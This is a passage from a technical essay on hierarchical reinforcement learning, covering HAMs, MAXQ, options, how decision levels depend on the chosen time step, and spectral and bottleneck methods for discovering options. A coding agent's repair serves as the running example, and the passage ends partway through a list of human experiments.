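Parr and Russell tested a HAM on a maze of hallways with obstacles, which had about 3,600 states. The top machine chose a direction at each intersection. The machines below it chose how to deal with each obstacle, and the lowest ones either followed the wall or backed away and tried again.

To find the best choices, Parr and Russell combined each state of the maze with each state of the HAM and removed every combination in which the agent had nothing to decide. This leaves an SMDP over the choice points, whose solution is the best policy consistent with the HAM. Such a policy is called hierarchically optimal, and MAXQ-Q does not guarantee finding one. Planning took 185 seconds, plus 866 seconds to construct the smaller problem, compared with 4,544 seconds for the original maze. The speedup was larger for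 learning, where ordinary Q-learning needed 9,000,000 steps to match what the agent with the HAM achieved in 270,000. Parr and Russell acknowledge that the gains reflect the knowledge they put into the machines.

To guarantee hierarchical optimality, a HAM needs a separate copy of a machine for each place that calls it, because the best choice may depend on what happens afterwards. In a HAM for the Taxi problem, the agent would have to learn navigation twice, once for Get and once for Put. Dietterich argues that this trade-off is general, and that an agent that seeks hierarchical optimality can't easily ignore parts of the state or reuse subtasks. *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2002) shows that the trade-off is less strict than it seems. Its agents completed partial programs written in an extended version of Lisp. On two variants of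 the Taxi problem, the agents ignored much of the state, remained hierarchically optimal and transferred skills from one variant to the other.

Dietterich also rebuilt one of Parr's mazes in MAXQ, but the translation was not exact. One of Parr's machines took a step back and then five steps sideways. A MAXQ subtask ends when the world reaches a certain state, so it can't stop after a set number of steps unless the programmer adds a counter to the state. Dietterich instead defined a subtask that ended after the agent had moved at least one square back and three sideways. Another machine moved forward to a wall and then followed it. Because MAXQ subtasks have no internal states, Dietterich replaced this machine with a subtask that called two others, which added a layer to the program.

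The maze had no irrelevant features, so the agent could ignore almost nothing. MAXQ needed 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for flat Q-learning and 4,300 for Parr's method. It still learned about ten times faster than flat Q-learning. State abstraction can't explain this gain, which probably came from the programmer's restrictions on what the agent could try.

### Levels as an order of calls

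The task graph suggests a new criterion for levels, the calling order. One activity is above another if it can start the other and regains control afterwards. Root is above Get, Get is above Navigate, and Navigate is above the four moves. Since the graph has no cycles, no two activities can each be above the other. The order suits driving, and *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* uses a task graph to connect map navigation with low-level vehicle control.

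The order of activities depends on which calls which, not on how long each lasts. In the worked example, Get lasted two steps, a move and a Pickup. Navigate is below Get, but when Put later called it to drive to Blue, that call lasted seven steps. Higher activities usually last longer because an activity must last at least as long as any call it waits for.

What an activity can ignore does not strictly follow its place in the calling order. In the Taxi problem, Navigate needs the taxi's exact square but can ignore the passenger, whereas Root needs the passenger's position and destination but can ignore the square when estimating the value of what follows Get. In Parr's maze, the activities formed several layers even though they could ignore almost nothing.

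A programmer can add or remove a middle layer, as with options and feudal managers. If the coding agent's Root chose between a rollback and a Repair subtask that called the three stages, the graph would match Michon's three levels. Having Root call the stages directly would remove one level, and the value would still divide exactly among the subtasks.

MAXQ cannot choose between these graphs. Dietterich states that the programmer has to supply the hierarchy, and hopes that later research will automate most of this work. Klissarov and colleagues warn that an agent can use more experience and computation searching for its own hierarchy than it would need to solve the task without one.

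## Do the levels depend on how the problem is described?

Options, feudal hierarchies and MAXQ graphs all let a designer add or remove layers. A decision may therefore have a level only once someone has chosen a base step and a set of activities. The options framework strongly supports this view.

### No fixed bottom and no fixed top

Sutton and colleagues define options on an MDP with a "lowest-level time scale" and treat a primitive action as an option that always stops after one step. In a footnote, they note that the base process could itself be an SMDP, with only technical changes to the framework. Actions in an SMDP can take any amount of time, so the base actions may themselves have parts.

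A language model writes a tool call as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The call is a primitive action if the base step is one call, but an option if the base step is one token. The option's policy picks the next token, and the option ends when the command is complete. The agent does the same thing under both descriptions.

The hierarchy has no fixed top level either, because options can select other options to any depth. "Repair the service" can be one choice within "keep the service running this month", which can be one choice within a larger option.

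### One behaviour, many hierarchies

Every hierarchical policy has a flat equivalent. Less obviously, a single flat policy fits an enormous number of hierarchies.

If the state includes the whole history of calls and results, the flat policy $\pi$ is Markov. We can then define any number of options that all follow $\pi$ and choose their termination conditions freely. Whichever option is running, the agent draws its next action from $\pi$, so the boundaries don't affect its behavior. A run of 40 tool calls can be divided into consecutive options in $2^{39}$ ways, or about 550 billion. These include the division into reproducing, fixing and testing, as well as a division after calls 3, 17 and 29.

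The flat policy matches the hierarchy after every possible history, so a tester who corrupts the logs or breaks the test copy will see the same reactions from both. To tell them apart, the tester would have to look inside the agent or watch how it learns.

Researchers meet this problem when they try to recover options from recorded behaviour. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) compares several methods on demonstrations in which an agent moves to a series of objects and picks each one up, so the natural boundaries fall between one object and the next. Two of the methods fitted the demonstrations well but divided them in degenerate ways. When the researchers imposed a minimum length on each skill, only about a quarter of the boundaries these methods drew were correct, and they found only about half of the correct ones. The paper's own method, LOVE, recovered the natural boundaries. Fitting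 the behaviour well was not enough to determine where one skill ended, so LOVE needed a further principle for choosing among the divisions that fit.

### Durations that overlap

Duration does not give activities a fixed order, because how long an option lasts depends on the state in which it starts and on what happens along the way. Suppose that "restore the service" is an option that calls either the repair or the rollback. It lasts 40 calls if the repair succeeds, 21 if the agent fails to reproduce the crash and then rolls back, and 1 if the agent rolls back immediately. "Reproduce the crash", one of the activities below it, lasts 6 calls or 20.

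The range of the higher activity, 1 to 40, contains the lower one's. With a threshold of 10 calls, an immediate rollback would put "restore the service" on the lower level, and a timeout would put "reproduce the crash" on the upper level. Within a single run, an activity can't be shorter than a call it waits for, but this doesn't help anyone who sorts activities by a fixed threshold.

### The repair in three logs

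The problem gets worse when the base step changes. Suppose three people log the same repair. One counts tokens, one counts tool calls, and one counts only the agent's messages to the user, who hears nothing until the repair is complete. If each call takes 50 tokens, the durations are:

| Activity | Tokens | Tool calls | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | 50 | 1 | inside one step |
| Test the fix | 200 | 4 | inside one step |
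| Reproduce the crash | 300 | 6 | inside one step |
| Write the fix | 1,500 | 30 | inside one step |
| Whole repair | 2,000 | 40 | 1 |

Suppose a rule assigns an activity to the upper level if it lasts at least $\theta$ base steps, with the same $\theta$ for every log. The whole repair lasts 2,000 steps in the first log, 40 in the second and 1 in the third. It gets the same label in all three only if $\theta$ is at most 1, which puts every activity in the upper level, even a single token, or greater than 2,000, which puts none there. Any threshold that separates some of these activities from others therefore gives the whole repair different labels in different logs.

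The result holds even without the log of messages, which may seem too coarse to count. A single tool call gets different labels in the other two logs for any $\theta$ from 2 to 50, and so does the whole repair for any $\theta$ from 41 to 2,000. Together these ranges cover every threshold that could put any two activities on different levels. With $\theta = 10$, for example, writing the fix is on the upper level and testing it is on the lower level in the log of tool calls, but even a single call is on the upper level in the log of tokens. A scheme with three levels needs two thresholds, and the argument applies to each.

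People who train language models already use all three descriptions. *SeeUPO* (2026) distinguishes token-level reinforcement learning, in which each token is a step, from sequence-level reinforcement learning, in which each complete response is a step. At the sequence level, a task that takes only one response is a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent makes a single choice and no further state follows. A repair that consists of one message is therefore a contextual bandit, with no sequence of decisions to sort into levels. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses two descriptions at once, indexing each trajectory by turn and by token within each turn.

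### What a change of step leaves alone

The calling order stays the same when the base step changes, as does a manager's authority over a worker. "Repair the service" starts "reproduce the crash" and regains control afterwards, whether the log shows 300 tokens or 6 calls in between. A coarser log may omit some activities, as the log of messages omits the three stages, but the rest keep their order.

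The level of a repair stage depends on whether we count from the bottom or the top. If we count from the bottom, the stages are one level above the primitive actions in the log of tool calls and two levels above them in the log of tokens. If we count from the top, with the repair as the top level, they are one level down in both logs. They would be two levels down if a designer added the goal "keep the service running this month" above the repair.

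The calling order is also defined only for a given set of options. The 550 billion ways of dividing up the repair have different orders, or none, and the flat policy has nothing to order. The criterion therefore still holds when the base step changes, but it does not fix the number of levels.

Ratios of duration also stay the same if the new step rescales every activity evenly. Writing the fix takes five times as long as reproducing the crash, whether measured in tokens or calls. A threshold of 10 calls also gives the same labels when converted to 500 tokens. But real tool calls vary in length. If each call took 20 tokens when reproducing the crash and 100 when testing the fix, reproduction would be longer than testing in calls (6 against 4) but shorter in tokens (120 against 400). With a threshold of 5 calls, no token threshold would then give both activities the same labels as before.

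A threshold in seconds would avoid the conversion. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish algorithmic time $k$, the number of steps an agent has taken, from physical time $t = k \cdot \delta t$, where $\delta t$ is the length of a step. Physical time doesn't depend on who keeps the log. But the durations of different activities overlap in seconds just as they do in calls, and running the same agent on faster hardware would move some of its decisions below the threshold.

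A plan can also keep its value when the length of a step changes, if the discount changes too. Tallec and colleagues replace $\gamma$ with $\gamma^{\delta t}$, so that the agent looks equally far ahead in physical time whatever the step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per call, an agent gives substantial weight to rewards up to about 100 calls away. If a designer made each token a step and kept 0.99, the agent would look only about 100 tokens ahead, or two calls, and a completed repair would be worth about two billionths at the outset instead of 0.68. The correct discount per token is $0.99^{1/50} \approx 0.9998$.

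Even with the right discount, the repair is worth 1 in messages, 0.676 in calls and 0.669 in tokens, because the usual formula doesn't discount the first step, however long it is. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) recommends discounting from the first step onwards. The value is then $0.99^{40} \approx 0.669$ in all three logs, although no useful threshold puts the repair at the same level in all of them.

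Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, study abstractions that merge states but preserve the dynamics and leave the agent's actions and observations unchanged. They prove that properties such as value functions and safety conditions carry over between the detailed model and the abstract one. Moving from tool calls to tokens changes the actions, so these guarantees don't cover it.

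### Can something real fix the base step?

The argument from the three logs assumes that all three are equally legitimate, which can be challenged. A machine's hardware limits the choice. Tallec and colleagues point out that a camera captures a fixed number of frames per second and that an actuator, such as a robot's motor, can't respond instantly. But these limits only set a minimum time between decisions. A robot whose motors accept 500 commands a second can also decide ten times a second, and nothing in the hardware makes one rate more correct than the other.

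A robot may not even have a single lower bound. Nie, Fu and Gao (2025) note in *Select Before Act* that robots usually contain several controllers that run at different frequencies. Their method lets the agent decide separately for each part of its action, such as each joint, whether to repeat the previous command or choose a new one. Repeating a command is about the simplest kind of option, and here one joint may be halfway through it while another is choosing a new command. The paper reports that this method learned more efficiently on a range of simulated control tasks than methods that made all the joints repeat or change together.

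For software agents the reply is stronger, because the environment responds only at certain moments. While a language model is writing a command, each new state is the old one plus a token. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that the environment executes a command only once it is complete, and treats the end of a command as the natural place for a reward. *Agent-R1* (2025) takes a whole round of interaction as the agent's unit of action. At the end of a command the agent learns something it could not have worked out alone, such as whether the test copy crashed. These boundaries are part of the interface, so a person who logs only tokens could still find them by looking for where text arrives from outside.

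The reply gives an auditor a good reason to count tool calls, and it shows that some base steps are better than others. But two problems remain. First, the count depends on the tool interface, which designers can change. If a developer supplies a script that reproduces the crash in a single call, six decisions become one, although the crash, the service and the aim of the repair are unchanged. Second, fixing the base step determines only the lowest level of the hierarchy. Two designers who both count tool calls can still disagree about whether the repair has three stages, five or none.

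### When the step changes the agent

Another objection to treating the base step as just notation is that it affects how well an agent learns. An agent that decides 50 times a second faces a different learning problem from one that decides 10 times a second, whereas describing a year as 12 months or 365 days changes nothing in the world.

Tallec and colleagues prove that ordinary Q-learning breaks down as the step shrinks. An action held for a very short time changes the state very little, so its value hardly differs from the value of the state itself:

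$$Q_{\delta t}(s, a) = V_{\delta t}(s) + O(\delta t).$$

The last term stands for a quantity that shrinks at least in proportion to $\delta t$. Suppose a bad action reduces reward by 0.5 units for every second the agent holds it. Its value is then 0.05 lower than a good action's with steps of a tenth of a second, but only 0.005 lower with steps of a hundredth of a second. If the agent's estimates are off by about 0.02, it can tell the two actions apart only in the first case. As $\delta t$ approaches zero, the values of all the actions become equal, so the agent can't use them to tell which action is best.

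Tallec and colleagues found that a standard method based on Q-values did worse or became more erratic on several simulated control tasks as the steps got shorter. A method that learns $(Q - V)/\delta t$, which does not vanish as the steps shrink, was much less sensitive to step size, though not on every task. *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (2022) reports a similar pattern on a different problem. With a step of 0.01, Q-learning barely improved, while two methods designed for continuous time remained robust. Rescaling does not fully solve the problem. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that methods of this type are still sensitive to how often the agent makes decisions when it learns the whole distribution of future rewards instead of the average.

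Long steps also have drawbacks. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compares controllers that choose a new trajectory segment every 32 milliseconds with ones that do so every 128. More frequent decisions limit the damage from a poor one, but they make it harder to tell which decision produced a result. At the slower rate, the paper's own method kept most of its performance and the other methods lost more. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) tests a trained policy on a balancing task at different update rates without retraining it. At the rate of the training data, the policy lost its balance, but with an update every 0.02 seconds it stayed up for the full ten seconds in every trial. The policy from ordinary Q-learning fell after about 1.3 seconds on average even with faster updates.

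These results concern how often an agent decides, whereas the three logs concern how an observer records decisions the agent has already made. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) draws a related distinction by calling for learning guarantees that separate how long a system runs from how often it updates its decisions. Logging the coding agent's repair in tokens doesn't change the repair, but training the agent to choose a new plan after every token would. The experiments therefore show that an agent's decision rate is real and has effects, and that an observer who ignores it when choosing a base step leaves out something important, but they don't show that the decision rate sorts decisions into levels.

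An agent could also find its own decision rate. *TARC* (2025) describes robot policies that choose how long to repeat each action and are penalized for every new decision. A radio-controlled car that had to drift and park settled at a steady rate and kept its reward high whatever the penalty, which suggests that the task tolerates slow control. But the researchers' limit on repeats still determined the rate, which was about 10 decisions a second with at most 4 repeats and 4 a second with at most 10. For a four-legged robot, a very small penalty didn't slow decisions, a moderate one slowed them without loss of reward, and a large one made the reward collapse. That task does impose a limit, since the robot can't walk if it decides too seldom, but the limit allows a range of rates rather than fixing a single correct step.

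### Relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about the more basic notion of agency. They argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, which consists of four commitments: where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. For example, someone could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having exactly that goal. Ruling this out requires a principle about which goals are meaningful, and the thermostat's behaviour doesn't supply one.

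Abel and colleagues don't discuss levels of control, but two of their points apply to them. Observers can't infer a system's goals from its behaviour alone, since a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything the system does. Similarly, they can't infer an agent's options from its behaviour when 550 billion divisions fit. The boundary of the agent also matters. Suppose the coding agent's test tool is itself a language model that decides which tests to run. If the boundary includes the tool, testing the fix is an activity with decisions below it. If the tool belongs to the environment, testing may be a single primitive action. The number of levels changes even though the two programs exchange the same messages.

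The levels are still not arbitrary, because once a designer has fixed the base step, the boundary and the set of options, whether one activity calls another is a matter of fact. Similarly, a passenger walking forward through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and each is correct in its own frame. A rule for choosing the frame is still missing. Abel and colleagues leave this question open for agency, and suggest that a frame might be justified by helping people to predict and explain a system. They describe their argument as philosophical and offer neither a formal definition of frames nor a proof, so the worked example supports the claim that levels depend on the description better than the analogy with agency does.

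### Hierarchy in the algorithm

Klissarov and colleagues argue that hierarchical reinforcement learning is "fundamentally defined through the algorithm, not the agent architecture". An agent may have one network for choosing options and another for carrying them out, a single network that receives a goal as part of its input, or one undivided network in which the options are only implicit. On this view, all these agents were trained using variables such as options or goals to shape behaviour that lasts for many steps.

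If they are right, the relativity argument proves less than it seems to. Two agents with the same flat policy could still have different levels, because one learned by improving three options and the other by improving forty separate calls. This difference would be a fact about their history, however anyone described the problem. It would also affect what they did next. If the tests for the service changed, the first agent could revise its testing option as a unit and leave the other two unchanged.

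Turn-level training is one example. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained language models to shop on a simulated website and to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They used PPO, in which a second model, the critic, estimates the value of each state, and the agent learns to favour actions that turn out better than that estimate. They treated each token as an action in one version and each whole response as an action in the other. The coding agent's repair would contain 2,000 actions in the first version and 40 in the second.

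Li and colleagues argue that the critic in the token version learns a poor average of two kinds of change in the state. Within a response the state grows by one token at a time, but between responses it grows by a whole block of output from the environment. They report better results with whole responses, though only in two environments and with small models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The two versions used the same computation inside the network and differed only in the quantities that training tried to improve.

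As with the two versions of FeUdal Networks, an outsider given the finished models would have to ask the developers how they trained each one.

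## Can the structure of a task fix where one level ends and the next begins?

Most of the 550 billion ways to divide the coding agent's repair into options look absurd. For example, no designer would put a boundary halfway through writing the fix. This judgement is a starting point for arguing that levels are more than a convention. If the sensible divisions follow features of the task itself, a rule that finds those features could determine the division, which the options framework leaves open.

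### Parts that interact quickly inside and slowly between

Herbert Simon and Albert Ando described one such feature in 1961, in work on economic systems, and Simon made it part of a general account of hierarchy in 1962. They called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. In Simon's example, a building's outer walls let no heat through, the walls between its rooms let through a little, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in a room reach about the same temperature within hours, but differences between rooms last for days.

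Over a short period, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, the other parts affect it only through a summary, such as the average temperature of the room next door. A level that decides slowly can therefore use the summaries and ignore the details within each part. In MAXQ, a programmer has to decide which details a subtask can ignore, whereas here the strength of the interactions provides a reason for that choice.

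### Four blocks in two pairs

A small Markov chain, an MDP with the agent's behaviour fixed, shows how to find such parts by calculation. Suppose an agent moves among the states of four blocks, where A1 and A2 form pair A, and B1 and B2 form pair B. At each step it moves to a random state in the other block of its pair with probability 0.05, to a random state in the other pair with probability 0.001, and otherwise to a random state in its own block.

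Give every state in pair A the number $+1$ and every state in pair B the number $-1$. For an agent in A, the expected number one step later is

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-1) = 0.998,$$

and for an agent in B it is $-0.998$. The pattern keeps its shape and shrinks by a factor of 0.998 per step. The factor is an eigenvalue of the chain, and the pattern is its eigenvector. The pattern with $+1$ in A1, $-1$ in A2 and 0 elsewhere shrinks by a factor of $0.949 - 0.05 = 0.899$, and so does the matching pattern for B1 and B2. A pattern that varies only inside a block and averages to zero there vanishes after one step.

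An eigenvalue $\lambda$ corresponds to a time scale of $-1/\ln\lambda$ steps, the time in which the pattern shrinks to about 37% of its size. This gives about 500 steps for the difference between the pairs and about 9 for the difference between sibling blocks. Differences between positions inside a block disappear in one step. The gaps between these time scales separate three levels (the state within a block, the block within a pair, and the pair), so the chain determines the number of levels.

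Changing the base step affects this criterion much less than it affects a fixed threshold. If someone records only every tenth step, each eigenvalue is raised to the tenth power and the time scales become 50 and 0.94 recorded steps, but their ratio is still 53. Recording every hundredth step hides the difference between sibling blocks, but the difference between the pairs remains and still takes about 500 of the original steps to fade. Uneven steps have a larger effect. If some tool calls take 20 tokens and others 100, the ratio measured in tokens can change by a factor of up to five in either direction, which could erase a gap of 3 but not one of 53.

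The gap depends on how often the agent leaves its pair:

| Chance per step of leaving the pair | Time scale between pairs | Time scale between siblings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 9.4 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 49 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.02 | 24 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 1.5 |

In the last row the gap between pairs and siblings is gone, so there is no reason to group the four blocks, and the number of levels drops from three to two. The ratio falls smoothly between the extremes, so someone still has to choose how large a gap must be to separate two levels.

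The same moves are possible in the first and last rows, and only their frequencies differ. The levels therefore depend on how the agent moves as well as on the world. The coding agent can roll the service back with one call from almost anywhere. If it does so once in a thousand calls, repair and rollback are far apart, but if it switches between them every twenty calls, they belong to one region. A developer could remove a level by retraining the agent, without changing the service. This is not a problem if the aim is to describe one agent's control, but anyone who based an approval rule on the gap between repair and rollback would have to check after each update that the gap was still there.

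Under this criterion, it is natural to label a step by the slowest boundary it crosses. The single-command rollback then counts as strategic although it lasts one call. But the label describes a change of state rather than a decision. If the agent considers a rollback and decides against it, it crosses no boundary, so an important choice gets the lowest label. Conversely, a chance server failure that occurs once in a thousand calls moves the agent across the slowest boundary, so the step gets the highest label although nobody made a decision.

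An outsider can estimate the eigenvalues without knowing how the agent works, provided that the log records the states, but this takes a lot of data. If crossings between the pairs happen once per thousand steps, an auditor would need about 20,000 steps to see twenty of them. The coding agent makes that many calls in 500 complete repairs.

### Bottlenecks and cuts

Researchers who want agents to discover their own options have needed a rule for where one level ends and the next begins, and they have proposed several. The lecture slides *Temporal Abstraction in RL* list states that the agent visits often, states that it visits often only when it succeeds, states where certain variables change, and states that lie between densely connected regions.

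McGovern and Barto's 2001 method follows the second idea. It gives a high score to states that appear in successful runs and not in failed ones. For the coding agent, "crash reproduced" would score well because successful repairs pass through it and failed ones do not. As Klissarov and colleagues note, somebody first has to classify the runs as successes and failures. The agent also has to solve the problem several times before it can discover anything, so the method cannot help it find its first solution.

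Other methods treat the states as points in a graph and connect two points if the agent can move from one to the other in a single step. A bottleneck is a small set of states that links large regions, such as a doorway. Q-Cut, which Menache and colleagues published in 2002, looks for the division of the graph that separates a start state from a goal at the lowest cost, where the cost is the total probability of the moves that cross the division:

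$$\text{Cut}(U, \bar{U}) = \sum_{i \in U,\; j \in \bar{U}} \sum_a p(j \mid i, a).$$

Here $U$ contains the start, and its complement $\bar{U}$ contains the goal. There are exponentially many such divisions, but an algorithm can find a minimum cut in polynomial time.

The minimum cut between a start and a goal can isolate a single state instead of separating two blocks. In the block chain, suppose the start is in A1 and the goal in A2. If each block has ten states, cutting off A1 has a weight of $10 \times 0.051 = 0.51$ and cutting off the start state alone has a weight of about 0.91, so the minimum cut falls between the blocks. If each block has twenty states, the weights are 1.02 and 0.95, so the minimum cut isolates the start state, even though each state's links out of its block are as weak as before. A designer can correct for block size, but that correction is another choice. The cut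 also depends on the start and goal. If both are in pair A, it never falls between the pairs.

Şimşek and Barto instead use betweenness, which measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. Suppose two rooms have five cells each, the cells in each room all touch one another, and a single doorway cell touches all ten. The doorway lies on all 25 shortest routes between the rooms, and no other cell lies between the ends of any route. For an MDP, they weight each route by the reward the agent expects to collect on it, so the bottlenecks depend partly on the task.

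Klissarov and colleagues consider bottlenecks useful for transfer because they mostly reflect how the environment changes, not what it rewards. A doorway is useful wherever in the next room the goal is. Bottlenecks are about as close as these methods come to levels set by the environment, but they depend on the environment restricting movement between states. In the block chain, the agent can reach every state from every other in one step, so a graph that records only which moves are possible has no bottleneck. A coding agent with full shell access is more like the block chain than like a building, because one command can overwrite any file or restore any version, so any regions in its state graph come from its habits.

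Klissarov and colleagues also concede that researchers do not, in general, understand well how aiming for bottlenecks helps an agent collect reward or plan faster. Without that understanding, a bottleneck in the graph is not yet a reason to put a boundary between levels there.

### Patterns of diffusion

Spectral methods work with the slow patterns themselves. They start from a matrix called the graph Laplacian,

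$$\mathcal{L} = D^{-1/2}(D - A)D^{-1/2},$$

where $A$ records how strongly each pair of states is connected and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $A$. If the connections are the transition probabilities of the block chain, the eigenvalues of $\mathcal{L}$ are 1 minus those of the chain. The pattern that separates the pairs has the value 0.002, and the patterns that separate siblings have 0.101. The smallest eigenvalues above zero thus belong to the slowest differences.

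Machado and colleagues turned these patterns into options in 2017. An eigenoption earns an internal reward for moving along one pattern $e$, equal to $e(s') - e(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. For the slowest pattern of the block chain, a move from pair B to pair A earns 2 and a move within either pair earns 0, so the option learns to cross between the pairs. It ends where the agent can gain no more internal reward. Eigenoptions ignore the task's own reward and are mainly used for exploration. They reduce the average number of decisions an agent needs to get from one random state to another. Later work on covering options builds a single option from the slowest pattern, to shorten the time a randomly acting agent takes to visit every state.

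In large problems, the natural end point is hard to use because neural networks estimate the patterns too inaccurately to show where the gain runs out. Klissarov and Machado (2023) therefore ended each option with a fixed probability at every step. The structure of the task still determines where the option heads, but the researcher again sets how long it lasts on average by choosing that probability.

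An agent can also learn the same patterns from experience, without building a graph, through the successor representation. This is a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state $s'$ after starting in $s$, with later visits discounted:

$$\Psi_{\pi}(s, s') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{S_t = s'\}\Bigr].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The subscript $\pi$ shows that the table depends on the policy.

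The table also depends on the discount factor. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the chain becomes $1/(1 - \gamma\lambda)$ in the successor representation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is 83 for the difference between the pairs and 9 for the difference between siblings. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are 9.8 and 5.2. The patterns stay the same, but the ratio between their values falls from about 9 to about 2. With the lower discount factor, the agent looks only about ten steps ahead, so a boundary that it crosses once in a thousand steps has little effect on the table.

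### Options that minimise planning time

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, object that methods of this kind do not optimise any precise measure of performance, so researchers can compare them only by experiment. They propose planning time as the measure. Given a task and a number $\ell$, the best set of options is the smallest one that lets value iteration finish within $\ell$ rounds. A companion problem is to find the set of at most $k$ options that needs the fewest rounds.

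The definition is trivial unless it limits which options are allowed. If any option were allowed, the best one would be the optimal policy itself, which solves the whole task as one choice. Jinnai and colleagues therefore consider point options, each with exactly one start state and one end state.

Jinnai and colleagues prove that both problems are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the task, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses the set cover problem, in which, for example, a city must choose the fewest fire stations that together reach every district. For any set cover problem, Jinnai and colleagues construct a task in which each district is a state three moves from the goal, and its routes to the goal pass through the stations that reach it. Value iteration advances by one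 move per round, so it needs three rounds to reach the districts. A point option from a station straight to the goal corrects that station's value in the first round and the values of all its districts in the second. Finishing in two rounds with $k$ options is therefore possible exactly when $k$ stations cover the city. An algorithm that always found the best options quickly would also solve set cover quickly.

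Settling for a nearly optimal set of options helps only if the task has no randomness. A fast algorithm can then find a set at most about $\log n$ times the size of the smallest, where $n$ is the size of the problem, and no fast algorithm can do much better unless P = NP. If the task has randomness, then under a similar assumption no fast algorithm can guarantee a set much better than the one containing every candidate option.

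A criterion can be exact even if it is hard to compute, so hardness alone doesn't refute this one. But an agent can solve an MDP in polynomial time without any options, and Jinnai and colleagues acknowledge that even their approximate algorithms take more computation than solving the task. They offer the algorithms as a benchmark for other methods. On an 11 × 11 grid of four rooms, they compared the best point options with options chosen by betweenness. The best options started close to the doorways, and with only a few options the betweenness method needed almost as few rounds. This is some evidence that bottlenecks matter because options placed there shorten planning.

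The criterion leaves the boundaries unsettled, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to derive levels from it. Several sets of options were equally good, and the researchers displayed one of them. Every option their algorithms generate ends at the goal, so a new goal brings new options. The boundaries also move when the number of options changes. In one six-state example, the best single option starts in the fifth state, but the best pair starts in the second and fourth. In a stack of levels, adding finer boundaries should leave the coarse ones in place, but here the original boundary disappears.

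Planning time also depends on the planner, much as a boundary set by a deliberation cost depends on the hardware. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which restates these results, limits its claims to value iteration and acknowledges that the model captures only part of how options speed up planning. Jinnai and colleagues add that options that help an agent plan may not help it learn.

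### The best hierarchy for a set of tasks

*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) defines the best hierarchy for a given set of tasks as the one that makes it easiest for an agent to discover good solutions to all of them, as measured by Bayesian model evidence. If all the policies that an agent could have with a certain set of options are equally likely, the evidence for that set is the proportion of them that produce the best behaviour on every task. In the paper's setting, this proportion is a product in which each choice that the best behaviour determines contributes a factor of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of alternatives.

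Suppose the coding agent faces ten tasks, and the best solution to each includes the same four calls for reproducing a crash, with three possible calls at each point. An agent without options has to get forty choices right, so the evidence is $3^{-40}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-20}$. An agent with the option "reproduce the crash" has to get the four calls right only once, but in each task it has to pick the option from four alternatives, the three calls and the option itself. Its evidence is much higher, at $3^{-4} \times 4^{-10}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$. With only one task, the option lowers the evidence from 1/81 to 1/324, so whether this boundary is a good one depends on how many tasks share the four calls.

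Solway and colleagues prove that the hierarchy with the most evidence also minimises the geometric mean, over tasks and subtasks, of the number of attempts an agent needs to find a solution by trial and error. This hierarchy also gives the shortest description of the behaviour. In the example, the ten solutions take about 63 bits to specify without the option and 26 with it. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* therefore treats the proposal as a case of minimum description length, the principle of preferring the model that compresses the data most.

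On a grid of rooms, the best hierarchy divides the grid at the doorways. In a simulation, an agent with subroutines for reaching the doorways learned much faster than a flat agent, and one with subroutines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three posts, the best hierarchy has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk.

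The model evidence used by Solway and colleagues comes closer than any other measure here to explaining why one division is better than another, but it still depends on the choice of base step. Once a script reproduces the crash in one call, an option for reproducing it saves nothing and only adds an alternative to each choice, so the best hierarchy drops it. The measure also assumes that the best behaviour is known, and equally good behaviours can lead to different hierarchies. For some choices among equally short paths, the best division of the rooms also isolated a single state near the middle of a room. Solway and colleagues considered this a nuisance and avoided it by selecting paths that matched the typical traffic through the grid.

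They then asked whether people divide tasks in the same way, in four experiments with members of the Princeton community:

- Forty people learned the layout of a town of ten locations by being tested on which locations were neighbours. They never saw a map, and every location had three neighbours. They then chose a site for a bus stop that they could jump to during later deliveries. After a correction for chance, they picked the two bottleneck locations as their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others.
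- Ten people made deliveries in a town of nineteen locations with one bottleneck. When they had to name locations on the shortest route, in any order, they tended to name the bottleneck first.
- Twenty-one people used the same town and answered whether a given location lay on the shortest route between two others. Their correct answers were faster when the location was the bottleneck.
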